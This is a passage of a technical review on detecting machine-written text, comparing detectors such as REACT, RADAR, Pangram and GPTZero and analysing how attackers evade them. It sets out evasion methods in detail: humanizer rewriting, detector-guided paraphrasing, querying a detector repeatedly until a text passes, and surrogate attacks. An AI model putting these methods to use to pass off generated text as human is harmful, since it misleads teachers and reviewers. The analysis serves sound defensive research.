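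A teacher who can run a generator for training can also run one for detection, so zero-shot detectors are a fair comparison. On RAID, REACT needed 128 labelled texts to overtake Fast-DetectGPT. Its accuracy was 79.3% with 32 texts and 84.6% with 64, against 86.4% for Fast-DetectGPT. The gap was wider at a false positive rate of 1%, where REACT with 32 texts caught 33.1% of machine texts, less than half of Fast-DetectGPT's share.

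### Labelling rewritten human essays

REACT labels a human essay as machine-generated once a model has rewritten it. Duan and colleagues call these rewrites data augmentation and don't count them as attacks. The label still determines how the detector learns to classify text that people write themselves and edit with a chatbot.

Masrour, Emi and Spero (2025) work for Pangram Labs, which sells a detector. In *DAMAGE*, they studied 19 paraphrasing tools and "humanizers", services that rewrite machine text so that detectors miss it. They put both human and machine essays through some of these tools and kept the original labels, so that the detector would ignore the rewriting and judge the underlying text.

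REACT's labels train a detector to flag any text whose final wording came from a model, while the labels in *DAMAGE* train it to flag text whose first draft came from one. The right choice depends on the school's rules. If the teacher lets students polish their English with a chatbot, a detector trained on REACT's labels would learn to flag students who had done nothing wrong. If she forbids it, those labels match her rule.

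The choice may also affect how well a detector recognises rewritten machine text. When Masrour and colleagues left the rewritten human essays out of training, their detector caught 96.8% of rewritten machine essays at an FPR of 5%, down from 98.3%. They didn't try labelling the rewritten human essays as machine text, so their result doesn't show which label works better.

The rewrites in RADAR's training set are all of machine text, and the evidence on how it treats human text rewritten by a model is mixed. Hu and colleagues reported that RADAR classified human news articles as machine text after GPT-3.5 had paraphrased them. Perrone and Romano, who treat such text as a separate category, found that RADAR caught only 12.2% of it at a false positive rate of 1%. Their tests used smaller models for the rewriting and covered stories and general web text as well as news. Those models also changed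 more of the wording in human texts than in machine texts, so the low figure may reflect the amount of rewriting as well as the origin of the text.

Nobody has yet measured how often REACT flags edited human essays. The four attacks that Duan and colleagues used all start from machine text.

### False positives behind the attack figures

A detector that flagged every text would have an ASR of zero. Duan and colleagues didn't report the FPR at the fixed threshold that they used for ASR, but one can estimate it. Their test sets contain equal numbers of human and machine texts, so accuracy and F1 determine both rates:

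$$\text{TPR} = \frac{F_1\,(1-\text{accuracy})}{1-F_1}, \qquad \text{FPR} = 1 + \text{TPR} - 2 \cdot \text{accuracy}$$

With 32 examples from RAID, REACT's accuracy was 0.793 and its F1 was 0.802, which implies a TPR of about 84% and an FPR of about 25%. The same calculation for HC3 suggests that REACT wrongly flagged about a fifth of the human answers. These estimates are rough because the published scores are averages over three training sets, but both false positive rates are far above the 1% that a teacher would want.

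REACT's advantage doesn't come entirely from flagging more text. With 32 OUTFOX essays, REACT wrongly flagged about 7% of human essays, against about 15% for plain RoBERTa, and its ASR was also lower, at 2.4% against 22.2%. With 32 SemEval examples, REACT's ASR was again much lower, at 12.8% against 45.1%, but its FPR was about 16% against RoBERTa's 3%. Some of that difference in ASR probably comes from REACT flagging more text of every kind. Comparing detection rates after the attacks at an FPR of 1% would separate this effect from better detection, but Duan and colleagues give that rate only for unattacked text.

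*DAMAGE* shows how much the threshold can matter. Adding rewritten essays to the training data raised the share of rewritten machine essays that the detector caught at its default threshold from 73.1% to 97.5%, but it also raised the FPR from 0.27% to 3.4%. When Masrour and colleagues compared the detectors trained with and without these essays at an FPR of 5%, the improvement was only from 95.7% to 98.3%. Most of the apparent gain at the default threshold therefore came from flagging more essays overall.

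RADAR did much worse in the same tests. At its default threshold, it flagged 79.3% of rewritten machine essays, but it also flagged 51.9% of human ones. Adversarial training had made it robust to rewording but had not made it safe to use on a different group of writers. RADAR had learned from general web text, whereas these essays came from school pupils and university students, many writing in a second language.

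### Attackers who adapt to the finished detector

REACT's attacker follows the detector closely during training, but the four test attacks, as Duan and colleagues describe them, neither query the finished detector nor use its verdicts. The most demanding attack has a large model rewrite text to sound human, which tests whether the training carries over to a stronger generator. But this attack resembles REACT's own training, since it also shows the generator examples of human and machine writing.

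Across all the attacks Li and colleagues compared, the average success rate against GREATER was 5.5%. But their own attacker, which chooses its changes according to the detector's answers, succeeded on 46.1% of the texts that GREATER had caught. Adversarial training still helped, because the same attacker succeeded 96.6% of the time against an ordinary detector, with about a third as many detector queries per text.

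Masrour and colleagues got a much better result. They collected rewrites that had fooled their detector, trained GPT-4o to produce similar ones, and had it rewrite 2,000 new machine essays. The detector still caught 93.2% of them at its default threshold and all of them at the threshold that gave an FPR of 5%. This attack was less adaptive than GREATER's, since the rewriter learned from one collection of successful rewrites and couldn't revise an essay after seeing the detector's output. The detector had also been trained on output from the tools that produced those rewrites. The attack also reduced the essays' quality. A language model that compared the GPT-4o rewrites with the originals judged the rewrite more fluent only 14% of the time.

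*DAMAGE* describes a large detector with a very large training set, so its result is weak evidence about one trained on 64 essays. *Humanized but Still True?* (2026) notes in its review of earlier work that paraphrasing guided by a detector can evade even robust detectors. The closest test of this for REACT would run its own attacker, with the final surrogate and the full pool of rewrites, against the finished detector. Duan and colleagues report no such test, so REACT's mean ASR of 10.0% applies to attackers who do not take the detector into account.

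## Whom free access to the generator helps

In REACT, the attacker and the detector both learn from the output of one language model, so free access to the generator helps the detector as well as the attacker. A student using a chatbot to write an essay and the teacher checking it can both query that chatbot as often as they like. But the student needs one essay that passes as human-written, while the teacher needs a rule that works on every essay.

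### What the student gets

The chatbot's first answer gives the student an essay, and further queries give him variants to choose from. Suppose the teacher's detector misses 5% of chatbot essays, each independently of the others. About five of 100 variants would then pass. If the student picks one blindly, his chance of passing is still 5%. If he knew the detector's verdict on all 100, his chance of having at least one that passes would be 1 − 0.95¹⁰⁰, or 99.4%.

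A stand-in for the detector gives him something between the two. Say he has a program that clears 80% of the essays that would pass and 20% of those that wouldn't. An essay that it clears then passes with probability

$$\frac{0.05 \cdot 0.8}{0.05 \cdot 0.8 + 0.95 \cdot 0.2} \approx 0.17$$

A hundred queries and a fairly good stand-in therefore raise the attacker's chance from one in twenty to about one in six. That estimate is too high if the variants aren't independent. A chatbot tends to repeat certain patterns, and if the detector has learned one that appears in all 100 variants, it will catch them all.

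The student can also use the chatbot's output to train a surrogate detector, a substitute for the teacher's. The chatbot supplies the machine-written half of the training data, but he still needs essays written by people. Without the real detector's verdicts, the surrogate learns only to separate human-written from machine-written text, and it may make different mistakes from the teacher's detector.

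Two good detectors can disagree widely on the texts that matter most to an attacker. *Why AI Detection Fails for Academic Integrity* compared the scores that two commercial detectors, Pangram and GPTZero, gave to the same scientific abstracts. The rank correlation between the two sets of scores was 0.72 to 0.74 on original and model-written abstracts, but 0.10 to 0.19 after a commercial rewriting tool had processed the abstracts. Part of the drop occurred because most scores were by then close to zero, which left little to rank, but one detector's score on a rewritten abstract was still a poor guide to the other's.

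### What the teacher gets

The teacher knows that a machine wrote every text she gets from the chatbot, so she can label each one reliably. *On the Effectiveness of LLM-Specific Fine-Tuning for Detecting AI-Generated Text* (2026) used such text to fine-tune language models to recognise the output of GPT-4.1 nano, a small commercial model. The fine-tuned models were 92 to 95% accurate. The best one caught about 96% of the machine texts, but its other scores imply that it also flagged about 6% of the human ones, which is too many for a school.

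The teacher can also ask the generator for a counterpart to each genuine essay, on the same subject and of the same length, so that her detector can't rely on subject or length to tell them apart. In *Large Language Model Turnover Undermines Screening for Artificial Intelligence-Assisted Scientific Writing*, Nakajima and Mizuno (2026) did this with 4,000 abstracts from before ChatGPT, having 23 versions of models from OpenAI, Meta and Alibaba rewrite each one. The teacher could likewise make 23 counterparts to each of her 32 genuine essays.

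A third use is hard-negative mining, which looks for human texts that the detector wrongly flags. The builder runs the detector over a large collection of writing known to be human, asks a generator for a counterpart to each false positive, and trains the detector on both. The detector then has to learn to tell, for example, a stiffly written human report from a machine-written one. According to the research group Epoch AI, Pangram's makers credit repeated rounds of this with pushing their FPR towards zero. But the method needs a lot of human text. At an FPR of 1%, a collection of 100,000 human texts yields about 1,000 false positives, while the teacher's 32 essays will most likely yield none.

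### Asking the generator to continue or rewrite the essay

The teacher can also query the generator about one particular essay. DNA-GPT, a detection method from 2023, relies on the fact that a model's continuations of a given opening tend to resemble one another, while a person may go on in a way that the model wouldn't. A test of this kind has four steps:

1. The teacher cuts the suspect essay in half and sets the second half aside.
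2. She gives the chatbot the first half and asks it to continue, say ten times.
3. She counts how many short sequences of words each continuation shares with the real second half, and takes the average.
4. She repeats this with essays that she knows to be genuine, and flags the suspect essay only if its overlap is higher than nearly all of theirs.

The test requires no training and uses the genuine essays only to set the threshold. It works best if she queries the model the student used. She can't reproduce his original request, which may have shaped the second half as much as the opening did. If he has had another model reword the essay, many of the shared sequences will disappear. A genuine essay can also be wrongly flagged if it quotes a poem the model has memorized.

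Raidar, a related method, asks a model to rewrite the suspect text and counts the changes, on the assumption that a model changes less in text that resembles its own writing. *Measuring, Localizing, and Reducing the AI-Like Writing Style of Post-Trained LLMs* (2026) ranked seven detectors by how well they recognised human and machine text at a fixed threshold. Raidar ranked below three commercial products and one other open-source detector. Querying a generator for each essay therefore does not guarantee a better verdict than a trained classifier gives.

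### Asking a model who wrote the text

The simplest query is to show a model the essay and ask whether a person wrote it. Until recently this worked badly. The best AUROC that Baidya and colleagues got by prompting a model this way was 0.909, well below that of their trained encoders. Mistral-7B, a small open model, scored between 0.36 and 0.54 on answers it had written itself, so a model is not automatically good at detecting its own output.

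Newer models do far better. In *Frontier models need only one text to unmask its human or AI author*, Desai, Bölöni-Turgut and colleagues (2026) gave several of them one text at a time with a fixed question, without examples or web access. On 36,427 documents from 24 collections, Google's Gemini 4 Carbon caught 97% of the texts written entirely by a model, as did Pangram 4.1. Gemini wrongly flagged one of 9,687 human-written English texts, and Pangram flagged none. One co-author works at Pangram Labs and another at Google DeepMind, so the test isn't independent of either product.

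These results are more useful to the teacher than another thousand chatbot essays, because the model needs no labelled examples. It has already been trained on an enormous amount of human writing, which is what she lacks. It is weaker on human work that a model has rewritten or polished. On a smaller sample, the leading models classified the wording correctly in 77 to 81% of such cases.

The student can ask the same question, however, and use the answers as a stand-in detector without training one. On 1,000 recent news articles, the newest models agreed with Pangram 93 to 98% of the time. But the student needs to know how the teacher's detector will treat a borderline essay, and that figure overstates how much the answers would help him, because Pangram judged most of the articles human and easy cases raise agreement.

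### When both sides can query the generator

Nakajima and Mizuno's experiment shows how well a detector trained on generator output can perform when human text isn't scarce. They fine-tuned RoBERTa-Base, the encoder that REACT uses, on 3,164 human abstracts and one machine rewrite of each. They used separate human abstracts to set the threshold for a false positive rate of 1%. When the training and test rewrites came from the same generator version, the median detection rate was 99.9%.

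Detectors trained only on earlier versions from the same company usually did well too, with a catch rate above 85% for 18 of 20 versions. The rate fell to 26.6% for GPT-5 and to 3.8% for Muse-Glimmer, an open model that Meta released in August 2026. Training on Muse-Glimmer's own rewrites raised the catch rate for that model to 97.4%.

A detector can catch 97.4% of the rewrites at a false positive rate of 1% only if the total variation distance between the human abstracts and the rewrites is at least 0.96. A detector that had seen enough rewrites could therefore easily tell them from human writing. The earlier detectors failed because they had learned patterns in other models' text.

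A real journal doesn't know which model an author used. Nakajima and Mizuno therefore tried several ways of covering all 23 versions at once.

| Detector | Human abstracts flagged | Typical share of rewrites caught | Muse-Glimmer rewrites caught |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trained on the right version | 1% | 99.9% | 97.4% |
| 23 detectors, any one of which can flag | 11.9% | Over 98.6% | 98.6% |
| The same 23, with thresholds reset for the group | About 1% | 99.3% | About 83% |
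| One detector trained on a mixture of all versions | 0.8% | 97.2% | 66.2% |

When 23 detectors run side by side, their false flags add up, although the total stays below the 21% that independent errors would give. The single mixed detector avoids this but misses a third of Muse-Glimmer's rewrites, despite training on some of them. It missed 37.9% when given all the available rewrites instead of one per abstract. Once the defender has a reasonable number of machine texts from every candidate generator, more queries may help less than knowing which one the attacker chose.

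Frontier models can supply some of that knowledge. In tests by Desai and colleagues, Claude Opus 5.5 named the right company for 98% of texts by models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google. For texts by models from eight other developers, the best models were right at most 35% of the time. They usually mistook texts by Kimi K3, an open model from the Chinese company Moonshot, for Claude's.

A defender can also use queries to tell when a detector needs retraining. Nakajima and Mizuno compared word frequencies between each pair of model versions. The more the frequencies differed, the worse a detector trained on one version did on the other, with a rank correlation of −0.85. GPT-5 and Muse-Glimmer differed most from their predecessors, so sampling a new model's rewrites would have given some warning before anyone submitted any. Detectors need checking against older models too, because those trained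 on the three GPT-5.6 versions caught at most 0.2% of GPT-4's rewrites.

### Changing the generator and changing the subject

Baidya and colleagues' benchmark from March 2026 suggests that unfamiliar generators are less of a problem. They took encoders trained on ChatGPT's answers and tested them on answers from five open models. On the same kinds of question, RoBERTa's AUROC stayed between 0.976 and 0.993. Simpler classifiers lost more, and one fell from 1.000 on the model it was trained on to 0.812 on another.

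Changing the subject matter hurt detection more. DeBERTa, a newer encoder, scored between 0.50 and 0.61 on a second collection of questions, whichever model had written the answers. With an encoder like this, the teacher would gain more from genuine essays on this year's topics than from a sixth chatbot's output.

The two studies seem to disagree about whether distant generators are harder to detect. In Baidya and colleagues' tests, the models whose answers were closest to ChatGPT's in an encoder's representation caused the largest drops in detection. But five of the six correlations were statistically indistinguishable from zero, and the generators were small models from a narrow period. Nakajima and Mizuno compared 253 pairs of versions, and their result also held for a detector that used only word frequencies. They also measured detection at an FPR of 1%, where it can drop severely while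 the AUROC barely changes. Their evidence is the better guide for a school or a journal, at least for scientific abstracts.

### A commercial detector at its best

A company that sells a detector can query every public model and buy or collect human text on a scale no teacher could. In *Artificial Writing and Automated Detection*, Jabarian and Imas (2025) tested three commercial detectors and an open-source one. They collected 1,992 human passages from before 2020, including news, blogs, novels, résumés and reviews. GPT-4.1, Claude Opus 4, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.0 Flash each wrote a counterpart of similar length to every passage. Each detector then scored both the human and the generated text.

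Jabarian and Imas also proposed a way to compare detectors whose scores mean different things. An institution first chooses a policy cap, the highest FPR it will accept, such as 0.5%. For each detector, it then finds the threshold that keeps the FPR on a sample of human text within the cap, and compares how much machine text each detector misses. This is the same as comparing TPR at a fixed FPR that the institution chooses. The ranges in the table cover the four generators. In the last column, they also cover the six genres, and a commercial tool had rewritten the machine text.

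| Detector | Human text flagged, threshold 0.5 | Machine text missed, threshold 0.5 | Missed at a cap of 0.5% | Missed at a cap of 1% | Missed after rewriting |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pangram | 0.0% | 1.3–2.7% | 0.1–0.4% | 0.1–0.3% | 0–5% |
| GPTZero | 0.7% | 0.3–2.9% | 100% | 0.2–2.9% | 26–77% |
| OriginalityAI | 0.1% | 2.7–37.3% | 0.8–23.0% | 0.4–13.7% | 2–21% |
| Open-source RoBERTa | 95.0% | 0.5–1.8% | Over 99% | Over 99% | 15–95% |

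GPTZero's miss rate was 100% because it scored 0.7% of the human passages near the top of its scale, so the only threshold that met the 0.5% cap on false positives flagged nothing. At a cap of 1%, it did well.

The open-source detector uses the same kind of encoder as Nakajima and Mizuno's detectors, which were almost perfect, but it was trained on GPT-2 output and was useless six years later. The two studies used different texts, so the comparison isn't exact, but it illustrates how much training data can matter when detectors share an architecture.

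Jabarian and Imas's lowest error rates are probably somewhat optimistic. They fitted the thresholds for their caps on the false positive rate (FPR), and a second set of thresholds for each genre, to the same passages they used to measure the errors. Their strictest cap, 0.01%, would allow only a fifth of one false flag among 1,992 passages, so a sample of that size can't test it. The results at a threshold of 0.5 don't depend on fitted thresholds, and Pangram's were still very good. Even at that threshold, finding no false flags among 1,992 passages is compatible with a true FPR of up to about 0.15%.

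Google's cloud research programme and two research centres at the University of Chicago funded Jabarian's work, and Jabarian and Imas declare no conflicts of interest. They expected their results to become outdated and recommended regular audits.

### The same product in later tests

Several groups tested Pangram again in 2026. In July, Jaeho Lee of Epoch AI published a test in which three models imitated known authors, using five passages by each author as a guide, and then wrote on the same topics from a plain request. In August, *Why AI Detection Fails for Academic Integrity* put abstracts by Gemini 3 Flash through a different commercial rewriting tool than the one Jabarian and Imas had used. Nakajima and Mizuno sent Pangram 400 rewrites from each of their 23 model versions.

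| Test | Human text flagged | Machine text missed | Funding and ties |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jabarian and Imas | 0 of 1,992 | 1.3–2.7% plain, 0–5% after a rewriting tool | University of Chicago, Google |
| Epoch AI | 0 of 495 | 0% plain, 10% imitating an author | No funder named |
| *Why AI Detection Fails for Academic Integrity* | 0 of 306 | About 3% plain, 97–98% after another rewriting tool | Thanks two University of Notre Dame bodies, and Pangram for the use of its service |
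| Nakajima and Mizuno | 1 of 5,000 | 6.5–79.8%, depending on the model version | Two Japanese public research funders, JST and JSPS |
| Desai and colleagues | 0 of 9,687 | 3% | Co-authors at Pangram Labs and Google DeepMind |

Pangram hardly ever flagged writing known to be human. *The uneven rise of AI-generated web content* (2026) found the same in a larger sample, where Pangram 4 flagged 2 of 20,100 web pages from a control period, although it missed 29% of machine text in languages other than English. A detector's false positive rate depends on which verdicts count as a flag. Isley and colleagues found that GPTZero's rate on old admissions essays rose about tenfold when they also counted its "mixed" and less confident verdicts.

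The share of machine text that Pangram missed, by contrast, ranged from none to nearly all. It was lowest for a public model's answers to plain requests, the kind of text a company can generate for itself without limit, and highest for text that had gone through a process the detector had perhaps never trained on.

The two results for rewriting tools are hard to reconcile fully, because the studies used different tools, generators, kinds of text and versions of Pangram. Scientific writing may explain part of the difference, since Epoch AI found that Pangram missed 25% of imitations of scientists but 1% of imitations of fiction writers. Thresholds can't explain all of it, because Jabarian and Imas's fitted threshold for novel excerpts was at the very top of Pangram's scale, and Pangram still missed none of the rewritten excerpts. Neither study measured how much of the original meaning survived,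 and some of the rewriting was poor. In one of Jabarian and Imas's examples, a rewritten news story about a bill that failed in a vote ends by blaming a court defeat that the original never mentioned.

By Nakajima and Mizuno's figures, Pangram missed about a third of rewrites on average. They had each model reduce a human abstract to bullet points and then expand these again. The ideas remained human, which may make such text harder to recognise than a plain chatbot essay. Pangram missed 45% in the health sciences and 27% in the social sciences. The company retired the version they tested, 3.3.2, at the end of September 2026, so these rates may not apply to its successor.

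### When only the attacker has the model

An attacker may have a generator that nobody else can query. *Readers Prefer Outputs of AI Trained on Copyrighted Books* (Chakrabarty, Ginsburg and Dhillon, 2025) measured how this can affect detection, using versions of GPT-4o that were each fine-tuned on one author's complete works. At a threshold where Pangram flagged none of the human excerpts, it caught 97% of the excerpts by prompted chatbots and 3% of those by the fine-tuned models. GPTZero's detection rate fell from 91% to zero. Fine-tuning a model and generating 100,000 words with it cost a median of $81.

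Free queries had little to do with this drop. The attacker needed an author's complete works and a way to retrain the model, and he could not have got either by asking the untuned chatbot for more excerpts.

Two explanations fit the drop equally well. Pangram's makers couldn't sample from the tuned models, so their detector may not have learned these models' patterns, just as detectors trained on older versions hadn't learned Muse-Glimmer's. Or the tuned models may write so much like the authors that there is little difference left to learn. Telling these explanations apart would require training a detector on the tuned models' output and measuring how far the rate recovers, but Chakrabarty and colleagues report no such experiment.

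Some evidence supports the first explanation. The style detector of Rivera Soto and colleagues still recognised models tuned to evade detection when its examples came from the untuned versions. But Chakrabarty and colleagues instead trained their models to write like one person, which may leave fewer traces.

Privacy protects the attacker less when he imitates a famous novelist, because a defender who suspects this can buy the same books, tune a similar model for a similar price and generate training text from it. If the student tunes a model on his own old essays, the teacher can do the same only to the extent that she has those essays too. Both then depend on how much of the student's genuine writing they have, as in the authentication game.

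A newly released public model is effectively private at first, because no one has yet trained a detector on its output. On the day Muse-Glimmer appeared, Nakajima and Mizuno's detector for Meta's earlier models would have caught almost none of the new model's rewrites, and a detector trained on a mixture of all 22 earlier versions would have caught less than half. Running 22 separate detectors together would have caught about 82%, but with many more false flags. Anyone could then download the model, produce 3,000 rewrites and close most of the gap in detection. Defenders can't do this with a model that stays on one attacker's computer.

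### When the detector's builder has a handful of outputs

Sometimes a defender can't query the attacker's generator but has a few texts known to come from it, such as posts from an account whose owner has admitted to using it. The few-shot results apply here. Ten examples were enough for the style encoder of Rivera Soto and colleagues and for Wu and colleagues' image detector.

Such examples can help more than any number of queries to the wrong model. In Nakajima and Mizuno's experiment, a detector with 3,164 rewrites by GPT-4 caught 0.2% of the rewrites by GPT-5.4. It is hard to be sure of the labels, though, because the detector's own flags are not enough if it misses most of what the private model writes. The teacher would have to rely on essays that the student has admitted to generating, and the student may have changed his method since.

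## What answers from the detector are worth

So far the student has had to hand in his essay without knowing how the teacher's detector would classify it. If he can test drafts on the detector first, he only has to find one that it misses, whether or not it reads like his classmates' writing.

### How many tries it takes

Goodfellow (2019), in *A Research Agenda*, describes the simplest attack of this kind. The attacker submits ordinary items until the detector gets one wrong, then keeps resubmitting that item. If the detector misses a share r of machine-generated items, the first miss takes 1/r tries on average, or 50 tries at r = 0.02. An attacker with 10,000 submissions would use about 50 to find a miss and get the rest through, so a detector with a 2% error rate would be wrong about 99.5% of the time.

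An unlucky attacker needs more than the average. The chance of at least one success in N tries is

$$P(\text{at least one success}) = 1 - (1-r)^N$$

At r = 0.02, this reaches 90% after 114 tries.

| Miss rate (r) | Average tries to first success | Tries for a 90% chance | Chance within ten tries |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 5 | 11 | 89% |
| 5% | 20 | 45 | 40% |
| 2% | 50 | 114 | 18% |
| 1% | 100 | 230 | 10% |
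| 0.1% | 1,000 | 2,302 | 1% |

Real detectors fall within this range or do worse. Pangram missed 1.3 to 2.7% of plain chatbot text in Jabarian and Imas's test, so an attacker who saw its verdicts would need 37 to 77 tries on average to get a text past it. REACT missed 37% of machine texts on RAID at a false positive rate of 1%, so the same attacker would need about three tries.

The formula assumes that every try has the same chance of success and that the outcomes are independent. That assumption fails if the attacker keeps submitting versions of one text. Suppose the detector misses 4% of versions on half of all subjects and none on the other half. The average miss rate is still 2%, but an attacker who picks one subject at random and sticks to it has only a 50% chance of success after 114 tries, because half the time he has picked a subject on which nothing will pass. An attacker who uses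 each answer to choose his next item, however, may need fewer tries than the formula gives.

Goodfellow concludes that improving accuracy can't solve the problem. To keep the attacker's success rate over 10,000 submissions at 5%, the detector would need a miss rate of about 0.01%. He also argues that adversarial training doesn't help, because a detector hardened against altered items can still miss as many unaltered ones. REACT's training also helped with unaltered texts, but its miss rate stayed far above 0.01% on most datasets.

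### A viral image and a school essay

The argument applies best to fake images. In Goodfellow's example, someone who wants to damage a political cause uploads candidate images from several anonymous accounts and sees which ones the detector flags. Failed attempts carry no penalty, and the attacker can change what the image shows because many different images would serve the purpose. One success is enough because the same image can then spread widely. It may be more credible than if no detector existed, because it has passed a check.

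An intruder trying to fool a face-recognition system at a guarded entrance is in a much weaker position than someone trying to get fake images past a detector. The intruder has to turn up in person, and the guard may arrest him after the first failure. He also has to get his own face accepted, whereas the person with the fake images can use any image that works.

A student who can't test his essay beforehand is more like the intruder. He submits every attempt under his own name, and at r = 0.02 his first has a 98% chance of being flagged. He can't reuse a success either, because the next assignment will be on a different question. But if the teacher uses a detector that anyone can query, the student can repeat the search at home for each new essay. He can have the chatbot write 50 drafts in an evening and submit only the one that passes.

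### Labels, scores and the detector's inside

An attacker can search by repeated tries using only the detector's labels, but scores give him more information. Suppose the detector flags anything that scores above 0.5, and two of the student's drafts score 0.97 and 0.62. Both are flagged, but the scores show him that the second draft came closer to passing.

Information theory limits how much he can learn from a label. If the detector misses 2% of his drafts, one label gives him on average

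$$-0.02 \log_2 0.02 - 0.98 \log_2 0.98 \approx 0.14 \text{ bits}$$

because he could have guessed nearly every answer in advance. A score rounded to one of 100 values could give him up to 6.6 bits, although the real figure is much lower if most drafts get nearly the same score. Attackers can also train a model against a detector's score, so that more of its output passes.

It is hard to tell how much seeing the detector's scores helps an attacker in practice. REACT's attacker saw only labels and GREATER's also saw scores, but the two experiments used different detectors, attacks and amounts of training data. A fair test would run the same attacker against the same detector, once with the scores and once without.

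An attacker who has the detector's weights can run his own copy and get unlimited answers without anyone seeing his failed attempts. Goodfellow points out that buying a copy of a commercial detector also makes this possible. With the weights, the attacker can calculate how a small change to an item would affect its score, instead of finding out by trial and error.

Yao and Juarez tested attacks on a published classifier that identifies which of 12 generators made an image. The classifier was 98.4% accurate on unaltered images. Attackers who knew its internals could make it name a wrong generator for every image it had previously got right. Attackers who had only a surrogate, trained on images from the same generators, still succeeded on 89.8%. Knowing the internals mattered far more when attackers wanted the classifier to name one particular wrong generator. They succeeded 99.3% of the time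 with that knowledge and 6.1% with only a surrogate. These figures don't carry over directly to a detector that decides between human and machine, because it has only one wrong answer for a machine-generated item.

### Rate limits, hidden scores and private detectors

Most honest users need few detector queries, so a rate limit is a defence that inconveniences few of them. If the detector misses 2% of machine-generated texts, an attacker limited to ten queries per account has an 18% chance of finding one that it misses. With 12 accounts, he gets 120 queries and his chance rises to 91%. The limit therefore works only if accounts are hard to get, for example because the provider checks identities. It also hinders newsrooms and schools that have thousands of items to check.

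Returning labels without scores makes it harder for the attacker to improve his drafts, but it doesn't stop him from submitting many of them. It also hurts honest users, because the teacher can't set her own threshold for her students' essays, and a wrongly flagged student can't show that the verdict was borderline.

A fully private detector gives the attacker no answers before he submits the real item, but the public can't use it and outside researchers can't measure its false-positive rate. Privacy may also protect it less than its owner expects. The surrogate attack by Yao and Juarez used no answers from the detector and no knowledge of how it worked. They tried it on seven published methods for identifying an image's generator, and for six of them it changed between 62% and 99% of the correct verdicts. The attack's success rate against the seventh was only 2.9%, but that method was just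 64% accurate on unaltered images. A surrogate can succeed without copying the detector if both have learned to recognise the same patterns.

### Detectors that change

Goodfellow argues that any fixed detector becomes easy to beat once an attacker has found a weak point, and that detectors should therefore keep changing while in use. Adding randomness to the verdicts isn't enough. If a fake image passes 60% of the time, an attacker who finds it can keep using it at that success rate.

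A simple changing detector stores every item it checks and gives no verdict on a repeat. The attacker can no longer reuse a success, so his overall success rate falls back to r or below. Goodfellow offers this as an illustration, not a practical defence, and it has several problems. If 1,000 people check the same viral photograph, 999 get no verdict. The attacker can alter the image slightly each time, which forces the defender to refuse near-matches as well. An attacker with his own copy of the detector could also collect many different successes in advance and use each once.

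Retraining the detector after an attack is a more realistic way to change it. But any such change makes verdicts less consistent. If an essay passes on Monday and is flagged on Friday, the teacher will find it hard to defend either verdict to a parent. A detector can also change only so fast without losing accuracy on ordinary items. Goodfellow therefore suggests combining changes with rate limits, so that attackers can't find weak points faster than updates remove them.

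### Several detectors together

A defender can also flag an item if any of several detectors flags it. If two detectors each miss 2% of machine texts, and their misses are independent, only 0.04% of machine texts get past both. The attacker then needs 2,500 tries on average to get one text through, instead of 50. If the second detector catches only half of what the first one misses, the attacker needs 100.

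The benefit of combining detectors depends on how much they disagree about difficult texts. Pangram's and GPTZero's scores for rewritten abstracts correlate only weakly, so the pair could be more useful to a defender than either one alone. But false flags add up, as they did for Nakajima and Mizuno's 23 detectors. Even two detectors, each with an FPR of 1%, can together flag up to 2% of genuine essays. The defender also has to pay for every detector. Only the combined verdict should be returned, because separate verdicts would show the attacker which detectors he still has to get past.

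### A detector with a secret key

Yao and Juarez's image detector, SPRINT, depends on a secret that an attacker can't learn from the generators, however often he queries them. A 256-by-256 colour image consists of 196,608 numbers, three per pixel. For each generator, SPRINT uses a secret key to choose 32 of these numbers, then trains a neural network on that generator's images to predict the 32 values from the whole image.

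Each generator leaves its own regularities in how pixels relate to one another, so a network predicts best on images from the generator it was trained on. To identify a new image x, SPRINT calculates the prediction error for each generator j:

$$e_j(x) = \frac{1}{32}\sum_{s \in S_j} (\hat{x}_s - x_s)^2$$

Here S_j is the secret set of positions, x_s is the actual value at position s, and x̂_s is the network's prediction. SPRINT selects the generator with the smallest error.

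To train a surrogate, the attacker has to guess which 32 numbers to predict, and a random guess has about a 0.5% chance of including any of the right ones. Changes that fool his surrogate therefore rarely fool SPRINT. More generator queries don't help him find the key, because the key doesn't affect the images.

Yao and Juarez tested SPRINT on 12 different generators and on six closely related versions of one generator. The attack figures cover only images that the detector had identified correctly before the attack.

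| Measure | 12 different generators | Six versions of one generator |
|---|---|---|
| SPRINT's accuracy without an attack | 99.2% | 98.8% |
| SPRINT's verdict changed, attacker guesses the key | 0.5% | 0.8% |
| SPRINT's verdict changed, surrogate trained on images alone | 1.0% | 0.9% |
| Verdict changed for the most resistant published method, attacker knows its inside | 31.6% | 41.8% |

The protection still works after a small leak. An attacker who knew eight of the 32 positions still changed only 1.2% of the verdicts on the 12 generators. He changed 16.4% when he knew 16 positions and 68.9% when he knew all 32.

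Hiding part of an existing method works much less well. Yao and Juarez kept secret 31 of the 63 image measurements that an older detector uses. The detector's accuracy fell from 93.6% to 77.1%, and the surrogate attack still changed 91.6% of its correct verdicts.

These experiments used only images of faces, and the attackers never saw a verdict from the real detector. SPRINT also identifies which known generator made an image, not whether a camera took it. It is wrong on about 0.8% of unaltered images from the 12 generators, so an attacker who could see its verdicts would find a mistake after about 120 tries on average, with no knowledge of the key. The key prevents the attacker from preparing an attack offline, but the defender still has to limit access to the verdicts.

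### Watermark keys

Unlike SPRINT's key, a watermark key influences the generated text, so the defender needs whoever runs the generator to cooperate. Someone who runs an open model on his own computer can leave the watermark out.

A watermark detector detects only text marked with the matching key. Hof (2026), in *AI watermarking has a decentralisation problem*, imagines 100 companies that offer the same open model, each with its own key. Anyone checking a post would have to submit it to 100 separate detectors.

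Some texts are hard to judge even with the right detector. The Next Web (2026) reports that the watermark test for Anthropic's model Claude works poorly on short passages, factual writing and computer code, where the model has few choices of wording. The test also can't distinguish text Claude wrote from text it heavily edited. *OpenAI To Watermark ChatGPT Text In The EU, Opens API Opt-In* (Southern, 2026) reports that editing can weaken OpenAI's watermark, as found in OpenAI's own tests.

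### Public access under the EU AI Act

Restricting who can query a detector gives attackers fewer answers, but it also prevents most people from checking suspicious pictures they see online. European law now partly settles who should have access. Article 50(2) of the EU's AI Act requires providers of generative AI systems to mark their output in a machine-readable format and make it "detectable as artificially generated or manipulated".

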